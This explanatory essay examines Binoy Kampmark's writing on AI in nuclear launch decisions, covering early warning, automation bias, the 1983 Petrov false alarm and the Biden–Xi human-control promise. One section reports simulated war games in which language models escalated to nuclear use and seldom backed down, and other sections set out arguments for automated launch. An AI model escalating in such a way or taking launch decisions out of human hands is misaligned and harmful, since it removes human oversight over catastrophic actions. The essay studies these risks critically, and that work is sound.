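# Binoy Kampmark on AI and automation in nuclear launch decisions

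## Who is Binoy Kampmark, and what has he written about AI and nuclear weapons?

Binoy Kampmark is a senior lecturer at RMIT University in Melbourne and a prolific columnist on war, diplomacy and law. In September 2026 he published a column arguing, with examples from the bombing of Gaza and Iran, that human control over military decisions is weakening because armed forces trust their software too much. Critics have a similar concern about nuclear-armed states, which are adding AI to the systems a leader would use to learn of a missile attack and order a response. They fear that the leader will only be approving what a machine has already decided.

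According to RMIT, Kampmark teaches legal and dispute studies and works on conflict, diplomacy, refugees and terrorism, drawing on law, international relations and history. He holds a doctorate and went to Selwyn College, Cambridge, on scholarships in 2004. In 2007 he won a prize for young scholars for an article on forced migration. His listed supervisions include a thesis project on misperception in American policy towards China between 1941 and 1963, a subject fairly close to the psychology of nuclear crises. His university profile lists nothing on the operation of nuclear forces or on computing.

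Most readers know him from his columns. RMIT named him its Academic Media Star of the Year every year from 2010 to 2013, and lists The Conversation, Eureka Street, CounterPunch and the New Zealand site Scoop among his outlets. Modern Ghana also publishes him. One archive page at Pearls and Irritations, an Australian policy journal, holds 49 of his columns from about ten months in 2021 and 2022. Their subjects include Julian Assange's extradition, demolitions in India, the decline of the koala and the last episode of the soap opera *Neighbours*. Two are scornful pieces about technology, one on facial recognition in shops and the other on Australia's failed COVID tracing app. He also regularly criticises Australia's alliance with the United States. He called the hypersonic missile plans of AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, an "idiotic, servile venture"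 that would make Australian sites more tempting to attack.

None of those 49 columns concerns AI and nuclear weapons, and neither do any of the twelve pieces that Open Forum ran between 2015 and 2025. No column by Kampmark on AI in nuclear launch decisions, or on Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 statement about human control, has turned up elsewhere, though he writes so much for so many outlets that one may well exist. The relevant piece is his September 2026 column. Kampmark is a commentator with a historian's training who works from public reports, so he is worth reading on politics and precedent, but readers need other sources for what happens inside a warning centre.

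### From a warning to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and send orders to nuclear forces. It begins with early warning, in which satellites, radars and analysts detect a possible missile attack and report it to leaders.

The American procedure is the best known. Satellites watch for the heat of rocket engines and can spot a large missile within about a minute of its launch; ground radars pick it up some minutes later. A missile fired from Russia at the American mainland flies for roughly half an hour, and one fired from a submarine off the coast may take less than half as long. Officers at a warning centre in Colorado check whether the satellite and radar data match, because the two systems work on different physical principles and seldom go wrong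 in the same way. The officers then state how confident they are that the attack is real.

If the assessment is grave enough, senior commanders and the president join a conference call. An officer describes the attack and the possible responses, which planners drew up long beforehand. The president then decides. In the United States, only the president has launch authority, the legal and practical power to order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may object, but they have no veto. In China, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the Chairman Responsibility System gives this power solely to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, a post that Xi holds.

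In the last step, transmission, a command post sends a short coded message to missile crews, submarines and bomber bases, and the crews check it against their own codes before they fire. Land-based missiles can leave within minutes of the order, and nobody can call them back.

How much pressure the leader faces depends on policy. Under launch on warning, a state fires after its sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land. This appeals to planners because missiles in fixed silos are easy to target, and a state that waits may lose them. But it leaves a short decision time, the minutes between a credible warning and the last moment at which the leader can order a response. After detection, assessment and briefing have used up part of the half-hour flight time, an American president might have ten minutes or less. A leader has far longer if the state is prepared to absorb the first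 strike and respond from submarines at sea.

### Where AI could come in

Nuclear forces have used automation and basic forms of AI for decades, as Rautenbach (2022) points out in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*. The new element is machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. Rautenbach thinks machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but also that its limitations, if left unaddressed, could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

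AI is most naturally suited to detection, since telling a missile plume from a harmless heat source is a pattern-recognition problem. Armed forces already use AI to identify missile launches, analyse sensor data and model escalation, according to a July 2026 text by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons that nuclear-news republished as *AI and the absurdity of nuclear deterrence* (2026). The campaign wants to abolish nuclear weapons and has no interest in making NC3 look safe, yet it describes only modest current uses. It is unclear whether such tools help. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, says AI in early warning could give leaders more time but could also raise false alarms.

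AI can shape assessment and briefing more deeply, because those stages require someone to interpret the data and suggest what the leader might do. In April 2020 the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, published *'Skynet' Revisited* by Michael Klare, a long-standing writer on arms control. Klare wrote that humans might keep the final authority to launch while machines did most of the work of judging the enemy's intentions and narrowing the possible American responses. The association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, published six years later, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI tools into conventional and nuclear command systems, and warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options generated by an algorithm.

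The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that present-day AI systems are dangerous enough without superintelligence or malice. These systems can amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

At the transmission stage, AI might find a working route for an order through a damaged network. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) covers the whole nuclear enterprise, including weapons, delivery systems and command infrastructure, and finds possible gains in the more routine work of predictive maintenance and operational planning. Speakers at a Federation of American Scientists workshop (FAS, 2025) likewise put logistics and maintenance at the low end of the risk. An AI output worried them less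 when there was no hurry and a person could check it, and more when it supported a rapid decision and no one could. By that standard, a forecast of which pump will fail next month is much less worrying than a judgement, eight minutes before impact, that forty objects on a screen are warheads.

In every case so far, AI informs a decision that a person still makes, and that person can reject its advice. AI makes the decision when the order to fire goes out without a person choosing to send it, including when missiles launch unless somebody intervenes in time. The Soviet Union came close to this in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system designed to pass on launch orders if a nuclear strike had killed the leadership, although it kept a small duty crew in the launch process.

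The strategic argument for that kind of delegation is that an enemy may doubt a frightened leader would retaliate, and a computer with launch authority removes the doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, examine how AI could make nuclear threats more effective in this way. Their analysis is not a recommendation, and even the anti-nuclear campaigners say that no government or strategist currently advocates putting AI in charge of launches. The AI Frontiers essay attributes this reluctance to self-interest. Elected leaders who proposed automating launches would face an outcry and probably end their careers, while authoritarian leaders are even less willing to delegate consequential decisions. That is a good reason to think a fully automatic launch is unlikely in the near term, but it doesn't apply to AI that only provides information, which an ambitious commander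 can welcome without giving up any power.

### What human control covers

In this debate, human control means requiring that a person, not a machine, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone objects to the requirement when it is stated this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired American general, saw a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch.

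It is harder to agree on how many of the steps before a launch decision the requirement should cover. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the official wordings. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the analysts who assess a warning and the officers who brief the president. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself. A United Nations resolution, quoted in CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), is broader and calls for human control and oversight of command, control and communications systems themselves, including those that use AI.

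Even the broad wordings are ambiguous. If a person at each stage only passes along what the software produced, whether that satisfies the American promise depends on what "in the loop" means. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds that states share no definition of human control.

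### The column of September 2026

Kampmark's column *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* (2026) is about this thin sort of presence, though in conventional war. It first appeared on 1 September 2026 at The AIMN, an Australian independent media site. The anti-nuclear site nuclear-news.net reposted it on 3 September, and On Line Opinion, an Australian journal of debate, ran it on 8 September. All three are the same column, so they count as a single piece of evidence for his views.

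Kampmark was responding to a joint appeal made in August 2026 by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, head of the International Committee of the Red Cross. They warned that the world was close to letting machines target people autonomously, and called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict and on those aimed at people. Kampmark saw little new in this. The same two bodies had asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign dates from 2012. He argues that such campaigns have achieved little because military establishments have an unshakeable faith in their machines, so human control is "increasingly thinned in favour of the uncritical human consumer of data".

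Kampmark supports his argument with examples from the Gaza war. In its first weeks, he writes, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to generate 37,000 individual targets, rating people by their links to armed groups. A second system, The Gospel, produced lists of targets, and a third, Where's Daddy?, tracked individuals before a strike. Officers were involved throughout, but Kampmark accuses the army of laziness in deferring to the software. The 37,000 figure comes from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which he links to. It shows the scale of the software's use but not how closely officers checked each name, so the charge of laziness is his inference.

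Kampmark next discusses the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. Kampmark calls the second objection brittle. Amodei had conceded that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and Kampmark concludes that the company was concerned about whether the systems were reliable enough yet. Two days after Amodei's statement, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Kampmark writes that American forces drew up and ranked targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which incorporates Claude. He cites Noor Hammad of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, who wrote that many of the places hit were civilian, including a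 school.

Applying this to nuclear launch takes some care. Targeting staff in Gaza and Iran handled names and buildings in bulk, day after day, and that kind of routine dulls attention. A launch decision would come once, to a head of state with every reason to be alert. In both cases, though, the people deciding have little time and rely on a picture of events that they did not put together and cannot easily check. The legal scholars Amoroso and Mauri and the philosopher Tamburrini make the link to launch decisions that Kampmark's examples lack. They argue that decision-support AI can push human agency to the margins while formally preserving human authority, and one of their two scenarios is nuclear early warning, where time is inherently short.

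Kampmark also addresses the defence that a human still decides. Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told reporters that there was no confirmed evidence of autonomous weapons directly targeting people on the battlefield. Kampmark calls this "a distinction with little difference". If he is right and the point also holds for nuclear forces, limiting AI to informing launch decisions protects people much less than governments suppose.

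## Why does he think AI could lead to nuclear war by accident?

Kampmark's September column contains only one step of the argument that AI could cause a nuclear war by accident. He writes that faith in military software has displaced "the scrupulous, incredulous decision maker" in choosing and hitting targets. Most of the rest of the argument comes from Melissa Parke, a former Australian minister who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Parke (2023) warned in Project Syndicate that AI would leave leaders less time to decide whether to launch, even if they kept that decision to themselves.

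The outcome they fear is accidental escalation, in which a crisis grows into nuclear use through error, false alarm or misreading, without anyone having set out to cause it. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leaders who plan to launch on warning have only minutes to decide, and newer weapons are cutting into those minutes.
2. AI shortens the time further, even if armed forces use it only in sensors and targeting.
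3. People who are short of time tend to accept what a machine tells them.
4. Warning systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening, and advisers sometimes misread events that are.
5. A leader may therefore order a nuclear strike in reply to an attack that nobody has launched.

Kampmark argues for the third premise, using Gaza and Iran as examples. He comes close to arguing for the fourth when he quotes Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross, who warned that an autonomous weapon may meet a situation its makers did not anticipate. Parke asserts the second. She also supports the third by citing the psychologist John Hawley, who concluded in 2017 that people are very poor at supervising automated systems and intervening when needed.

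### How many minutes a leader has

There is broad agreement that leaders would have little time to verify an alert and consult. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* judges that they now have less time than at any point since the Cold War, citing Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons. That wording leaves open whether leaders had just as little time during the Cold War. Over intercontinental distances, a hypersonic glider takes about as long to arrive as an ordinary ballistic missile. But it flies lower, so ground radars detect it later, and leaders mainly lose radar confirmation of the first satellite report.

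A rough calculation shows where AI might help or hurt. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites need one minute to detect it, and officers need 12 more to assess the warning and brief the president. The order must go out seven minutes before impact for the land-based missiles to escape. The president then has 30 − 1 − 12 − 7 = 10 minutes to decide. The 30-minute flight and the 10 minutes left over are standard estimates. The split of the other 20 minutes is assumed, as are the changes in the lower rows of the table.

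| Case | Briefing ends | Last moment for an order | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new AI | Minute 13 | Minute 23 | 10 minutes |
| AI halves assessment and briefing | Minute 7 | Minute 23 | 16 minutes |
| AI does the same, but faster enemy attacks on communications bring the deadline forward by ten minutes | Minute 7 | Minute 13 | 6 minutes |
| AI does the same, but the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes 14 minutes | Minute 7 | Minute 7 | None |

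In a reply for Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, Messmer argues that AI in early warning could give leaders more time (second row). Agahi (2026) makes a similar case in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* for the American system, whose early warning is already partly automated. Agahi argues that better software could improve how officers process and verify warnings and present them to leaders.

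Parke's claim depends on something like the third row. AI doesn't make missiles fly faster, so putting it in a state's own sensors should by itself leave that state's leader with more time. The leader has less time only if the other side also speeds up, or if commanders come to expect a decision as soon as the software produces its assessment. Both are plausible, but putting AI into a sensor doesn't necessarily lead to either.

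The argument is more convincing about the days before a launch. If both sides use AI to find and strike conventional targets, leaders may have hours between moves instead of days. They would be tired and frightened when a warning arrived, and more likely to believe it. Kampmark doesn't address Messmer's reply, and his column doesn't discuss early warning or how much time a president would have.

### The false alarm of September 1983

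On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. According to *Happy Stanislav Petrov Day* (Matey-Coste, 2026), a siren sounded, Petrov's screen turned red, and the system reported five American missiles on their way and rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Soviet leaders already feared an American first strike, and their intelligence services had spent two years looking for signs of one.

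Petrov correctly reported a false alarm; sunlight had triggered the satellites' sensors. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles, and that ground radar had shown nothing. But he was far from certain. "I knew perfectly well that nobody would be able to correct my mistake," he told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). He also said that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, while he had a civilian education, and he believed that another officer would have raised the alarm. *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise warns that an officer who simply trusted the system might have set off a nuclear war.

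Petrov is exactly the kind of incredulous decision maker whose disappearance Kampmark regrets. But even if he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch, and their radars would have shown no missiles. Warning systems have failed at other times too, and people have so far caught the failures. In 1979 a training exercise loaded into an American warning computer looked like a mass Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty chip produced similar alarms. Both times, officers checked the alarms against their satellites and radars and found no missiles.

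According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Petrov was a software engineer and had ten minutes to make his judgement. He had that time to assess the warning, while others would decide whether to launch. This matters for Messmer's reply because the six minutes the president gains in the second row of the table are taken from the time officers like Petrov have to question a warning. The change is worthwhile if the software checks warnings better than the officers did, but otherwise the president gets more time to consider a less reliable warning.

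Celeo Ramirez, writing at the Times of Israel, doubts that software could have done what Petrov did. He argues that an algorithm has no gut feeling and acts whenever its confidence score passes a set threshold. But programmers could write Petrov's stated reasons into software as rules to distrust a very small attack and wait for radar.

The harder problem is that real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any night is 1 in 100,000, and that a system which would almost never miss one also raises a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Then about 99 in 100 alarms are false, and an officer who doubts every alarm will nearly always be right. Suppose AI then cuts false alarms a hundredfold, to 1 night in 100,000. Each alarm would have an even chance of being real, and an officer would find it much harder to dismiss. Even if officers believed every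 alarm from the new system, it would still be safer than the old one unless they had been catching more than 99 in 100 of the old false alarms. In the known serious cases, they have caught all of them.

Nobody can measure these rates accurately in advance. Machine learning needs examples, and there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack. Engineers can train a system on missile tests and simulations, but the 1983 false alarm came from sunlight conditions that the designers had not planned for. Kampmark quotes Gisel asking how anyone can limit an autonomous weapon if nobody can predict what it will do, and the same question applies here.

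### Whether people question the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found it in a 1999 laboratory experiment in which people did simulated flight tasks, some with only instruments and others with an automated aid as well. The aid occasionally failed, and the people who had it missed far more of the events it didn't flag than the people without it did. Many also followed its wrong advice when the instruments contradicted it.

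Hawley's evidence came from the Patriot, an American air-defence system that he had studied for the US Army. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the software mistook the aircraft for enemy missiles. The crews could intervene but had very little time to do so. These shootdowns resemble nuclear early warning more closely than Kampmark's examples do, since the operators were watching for incoming missiles and feared what would happen if they waited. But a Patriot crew can fire on its own, whereas a nuclear warning passes through several people and at least two kinds of sensor before it reaches a president.

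Machine learning may make the bias harder to correct. Messmer points out that a neural network's reasoning is hard to follow and that people can't always reproduce its result, so operators may lack the information as well as the time to challenge a wrong answer. Petrov could doubt his system partly because he understood how it might fail, but an officer who receives a confidence score from a neural network may have no reason to doubt it beyond a general belief that software makes mistakes.

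In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (CNN, 2026) describe a false intelligence report, prepared using AI, that circulated in the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response.

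CNN's account relies on unnamed sources, the alarm concerned a ship's cargo rather than missiles in flight, and the people involved had time to find the mistake. Even so, the incident is the best real example so far of the predicted danger. A false report that AI had helped to produce got past the people who should have checked it, and American forces began planning action against a ship from China, another nuclear-armed state. If they had acted on the report, the first American move in a crisis with China would have been a response to something that never happened. The incident supports Kampmark's worry about uncritical consumers of data much more than Parke's worry about time, because nobody had to decide within ten minutes.

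Slovic and Lin, writing in October 2026, focus on how the leader at the end of this chain thinks. Slovic is known for his research on psychic numbing, in which people's concern doesn't grow with the number of lives at stake. A photograph of one death can move a person more than a table that records a million. A president choosing among strike options would see the deaths as numerical estimates, and software that produced those estimates quickly and neatly might make them even easier to ignore.

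The flood of information that Slovic and Lin expect in a crisis also complicates the arithmetic in the table, which treats every minute as equally useful. Sixteen minutes spent on forty AI-generated assessments may leave less time to think than ten minutes with one officer and a map. Whether AI helps would then depend on how much of its output reaches the president and who decides what to leave out. Slovic and Lin have no nuclear case to support this and are extrapolating from what psychologists know about judgement under stress. That seems reasonable, since a president gets no more practice at this decision than anyone else.

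### AI advisers in simulated crises

An accident could also begin with bad advice about a real event. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* reports that the scenarios included border conflicts, resource shortages and threats to a state's survival, and that the models chose from actions ranging from diplomacy to all-out nuclear war. They took 329 turns and wrote about 780,000 words to explain their choices.

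In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that 76% of the games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, meaning large-scale strikes on the enemy's homeland. Strategic strikes happened three times. Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear weapons as one instrument among others. GPT-5.2 was more restrained and tended to limit its strikes to military targets, away from cities.

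The models were also bad at backing down. *Shall we play a game*, Payne's own account from King's College London, reports that a side facing tactical nuclear use de-escalated only 25% of the time. The ladder included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight. The result most relevant to accidents, reported by TechSpot, is that in 86% of the games an action went further than the model intended, based on its own reasoning.

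These results may not reveal much about real crises. The models played heads of state, a role no government has given them, and their choices had no real consequences. No people played the same games, so the study can't show that humans would have been more careful with the same menu and instructions. Three models and 21 games are a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three. The games also tested only deliberate choices, not what happens when a tired officer receives a false warning with an AI summary attached.

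A critical article in War on the Rocks, an American military affairs journal, said Payne's work was more carefully qualified than most headlines about it. Payne told Axios that no one is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is more concerned about AI that advises human strategists and shapes their discussions, which he says is already happening. AI Frontiers argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political and military decision, so AI will not have the role such studies give it. That answers the fear of a machine in charge, but a leader can still act on bad advice. The simulated war games give governments a reason to test any AI adviser for a tendency to escalate before using it in a crisis.

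### The case for an automated response

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, American specialists at a research institute and an air force college, drew the opposite conclusion from the same shrinking window for ordering a launch. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a repost of Ross Andersen's essay for *The Atlantic*, describes their case. They argued that if new technologies shrank the window further, an enemy might hope to strike before any order went out. They therefore wanted to back up the American deterrent with an AI that could make launch decisions at the speed of computation. Andersen agrees with them about the window but thinks their remedy is wrong.

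Their model was the Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), Perimeter had to detect signs of a nuclear explosion and the loss of the leadership before its three-person duty crew launched the small command rockets that would set off the remaining missiles. The article reports that Tom Nichols, then a professor at the US Naval War College, objected that taking people out of the process could lead to an accidental launch.

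Perimeter's design partly meets that objection. Because it waited for explosions, a Soviet leader could let a doubtful warning pass, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Perimeter would not have launched missiles in response to the five reflections in the Petrov incident. An automated system that had to launch its missiles before the incoming warheads landed would need to act on the warning alone, so a false alarm alone could start a war.

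In Schwartz and Horowitz's analysis, an automated threat is credible because the machine is indifferent to consequences. That indifference would also remove the last chance for someone to notice that five missiles make no sense as a first strike. The United States can also make its retaliation credible by less drastic means, because its submarines at sea could survive an attack on the silos. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that submarines are of little use if nobody is left to send them an order, but that is a good argument for sturdier communications and a clear line of succession. Those measures would allow more time for a decision without handing it to a computer.

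Kampmark does not answer Lowther and McGiffin either. He complains that people defer to software when they ought to question it, whereas Lowther and McGiffin worry that people would be too slow or already dead. To answer them, he would need Nichols's argument about accidental launch, which he has not yet made in print.

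## What does he make of the Biden–Xi promise of human control?

Readers can only infer Kampmark's opinion of the Biden–Xi statement. The best clue is his October column *Perilous Surrender* (2026), which gives the Pentagon some credit for insisting on human accountability for AI-written software but suspects this caution won't last. He would probably be just as suspicious of the promise made in Lima. Most specialists who criticise that promise instead complain that it is easy to keep because it covers so little.

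### What Biden and Xi agreed

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit and two months before Biden left office. According to the White House summary of the meeting, the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". They also agreed to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary included the same commitment on nuclear weapons.

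The sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, and commentators often overstate its scope. Shanahan writes that the two presidents agreed AI must never supplant human judgement in authorising or executing a launch. "Executing" would include the work of the command posts and missile crews that carry out an order, but the agreed sentence covers only the decision.

Washington had promised more in a 2022 United Nations working paper. As Shanahan notes, the United States, Britain and France committed themselves there to human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The State Department put the same language into a draft of its political declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary guidelines open to any state. The final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. American diplomats sought partners beyond Britain and France for both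 that declaration and the Biden–Xi promise, and neither text includes the word "informing".

The approach to China became public in May 2024. Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons* quotes Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, saying that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. Later that month, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the two governments' first talks on AI, which Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the previous November. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Xi's agreement six months later was therefore a diplomatic gain.

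The promise was only a sentence in two official summaries. It has no legal force and provides for no inspections, and neither government has said what human control requires in practice. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that keeping a human in the loop has historically meant having people check the information that NC3 provides, deal with technical faults, and make the launch decision. The Lima statement reserves only the launch decision for a person. The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship that set off American military planning in the spring of 2026 would not have broken the promise.

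### Kampmark on official assurances

*Perilous Surrender* is about the Pentagon's rush to adopt AI. In December 2025 the department announced GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. The following month its head, Pete Hegseth, called for an "AI-first" fighting force. Kampmark calls all this a "cognitive surrender".

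Kampmark then discusses guidance that the Pentagon's chief information officer signed on 31 August 2026. Under it, developers must treat any code that AI has written or altered as unverified, and people remain fully accountable for how the code works. He thinks the guidance "may well be temporary" because Hegseth, in a speech on 30 September, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to exist by October 2027.

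Kampmark offers little evidence for that prediction, which is his own judgement rather than an expert's. A new command for autonomous weapons shows that the Pentagon is moving towards using more of them, but it doesn't show that the department will drop a rule about who is responsible for faulty code. Such a rule would be more useful to a force with more autonomous weapons.

The comparison with Lima is also imperfect, because Kampmark's suspicion fits the Pentagon guidance better than the Lima promise. The department's own staff have to follow the guidance and may find it a nuisance when they are in a hurry. Under the Lima promise, two presidents keep a power that they have every reason to want.

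More than promises or new laws, he would prefer decision makers who question the software's output. In his September column he doubted that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons could overcome the military's faith in machines, so he would presumably not expect much from a binding version of the Lima statement either. No treaty can make decision makers skeptical, though governments could train officers to challenge AI output and give them time to do it.

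### AI that reaches the president indirectly

Shanahan supports the Lima statement and calls the consensus behind it encouraging, but he worries that it overshadows a harder problem. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a vast number of ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could. Shanahan thinks AI is almost certain to enter these neighbouring systems. An error in one could then spread to others, and the people advising a president might not know that AI had shaped their view of the crisis.

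One of Shanahan's examples is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing imagery with AI, which he once ran. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which Kampmark criticises for its part in the bombing of Iran, grew out of that programme. Shanahan's example supplies a link that Kampmark's argument needs, because software that ranks targets in a conventional war can also help shape leaders' understanding of events if the war turns nuclear.

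In his AI Frontiers essay, Peter W. Singer expects leaders to keep the launch decision even if governments change or ignore their laws. He thinks the studies and films in which AI starts a nuclear war depend on a leader bringing it into the decision, for instance by asking it for advice. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, agrees that leaders are unlikely to hand the launch decision to AI. In New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, he writes that Biden and Xi dealt only with "low-hanging fruit".

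Singer and Ford are probably right about the launch itself, but Shanahan's concern doesn't depend on anyone asking a computer whether to fire. A president who would never consult a chatbot still reads intelligence assessments, and an analyst may have used AI to draft one. When Shanahan made this argument in September 2025, American agencies were still piloting generative AI. Three months later, the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil. Kampmark's October column thus records the spread that Shanahan had predicted, and it is better evidence for Shanahan's concern than for the idea that leaders will abandon their promise.

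The content of AI-drafted advice matters too. Pearls and Irritations' *AI's inclination to 'go nuclear'* describes a study that gave human experts and AI models the same imagined conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan. The models were more aggressive than the experts and reacted more strongly to changes in the scenario. The study provides a human comparison that Payne's war games lacked, but neither shows how a president would respond to such advice.

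Shanahan's remedies are mostly administrative. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and he wants commanders to map how AI in conventional systems could influence a nuclear decision. Disclosure alone may not achieve much, because if almost every document carries a note that AI helped to write it, readers will soon ignore the note. The note would be more useful if it recorded what the AI did and whether anyone had checked the result against an independent source, as warning officers check satellite data against radar.

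Shanahan is less convincing when he writes that there is no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3. In the same article, he quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, telling senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". Cotton added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Shanahan's claim is compatible with Cotton's statement only if Cotton meant uses of AI outside the formal nuclear procedures, and outsiders have no good way to find out. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe both Washington and Beijing as opaque about AI's role in their nuclear command systems.

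### A motive for breaking the promise

Schwartz and Horowitz give the best reason to think that a leader might one day want to automate a launch. They write in War on the Rocks about coercion, the use of threats to make an opponent back down. Leaders do make nuclear threats, as Donald Trump did in 2017 when he promised North Korea "fire and fury". But an opponent may think a leader is bluffing, because using nuclear weapons would bring disgrace and perhaps retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that automation appeals because neither prospect would stop a computer from launching.

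Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and was making nuclear threats. The experiments varied whether humans or an automated system would carry out the threat, and compared how credible participants found it and how willing they were to back down. Automation could increase both. Schwartz and Horowitz had registered the design in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a convenient result afterwards.

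Including politicians makes the experiment more informative than an ordinary opinion survey, but reading about a crisis is very different from being in one. The participants could also take for granted that the system was automatic, while a real opponent would have to wonder whether the leader had secretly kept an off switch. The opponent would then doubt whether the leader had really given up control, rather than whether the leader would fire, and using a computer can't resolve that doubt.

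Perimeter offers little support for the theory. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not have frightened anyone into backing down. It was meant to ensure retaliation, which is closer to what Lowther and McGiffin want.

The Lima promise also has more force than its lack of inspections suggests, because an automated threat works only if the opponent knows about it. A leader who wanted to coerce others this way would have to break the promise openly and face the political consequences. But a government can quietly install AI in early warning systems without breaking the promise.

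However, a leader who switched on an automated system could claim to have decided in advance to launch if certain conditions were met. The Lima wording doesn't make clear whether that counts as human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi could have closed this loophole by requiring a person to approve each launch after seeing the warning.

### What governments have done since

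The principle has survived in American policy. In December 2024 Congress wrote into the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. At least one senior commander, Cotton, repeated the commitment in testimony three months later, after Trump had taken office.

Progress between Washington and Beijing is harder to find. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts proposed new safeguards for military AI. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) says their plan builds on the principle that Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024, which suggests that Trump and Xi have not produced a stronger one. The experts worry that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave the other side minutes to work out whether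 a government was behind it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, the proposals include putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over serious cyberattacks, and creating a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

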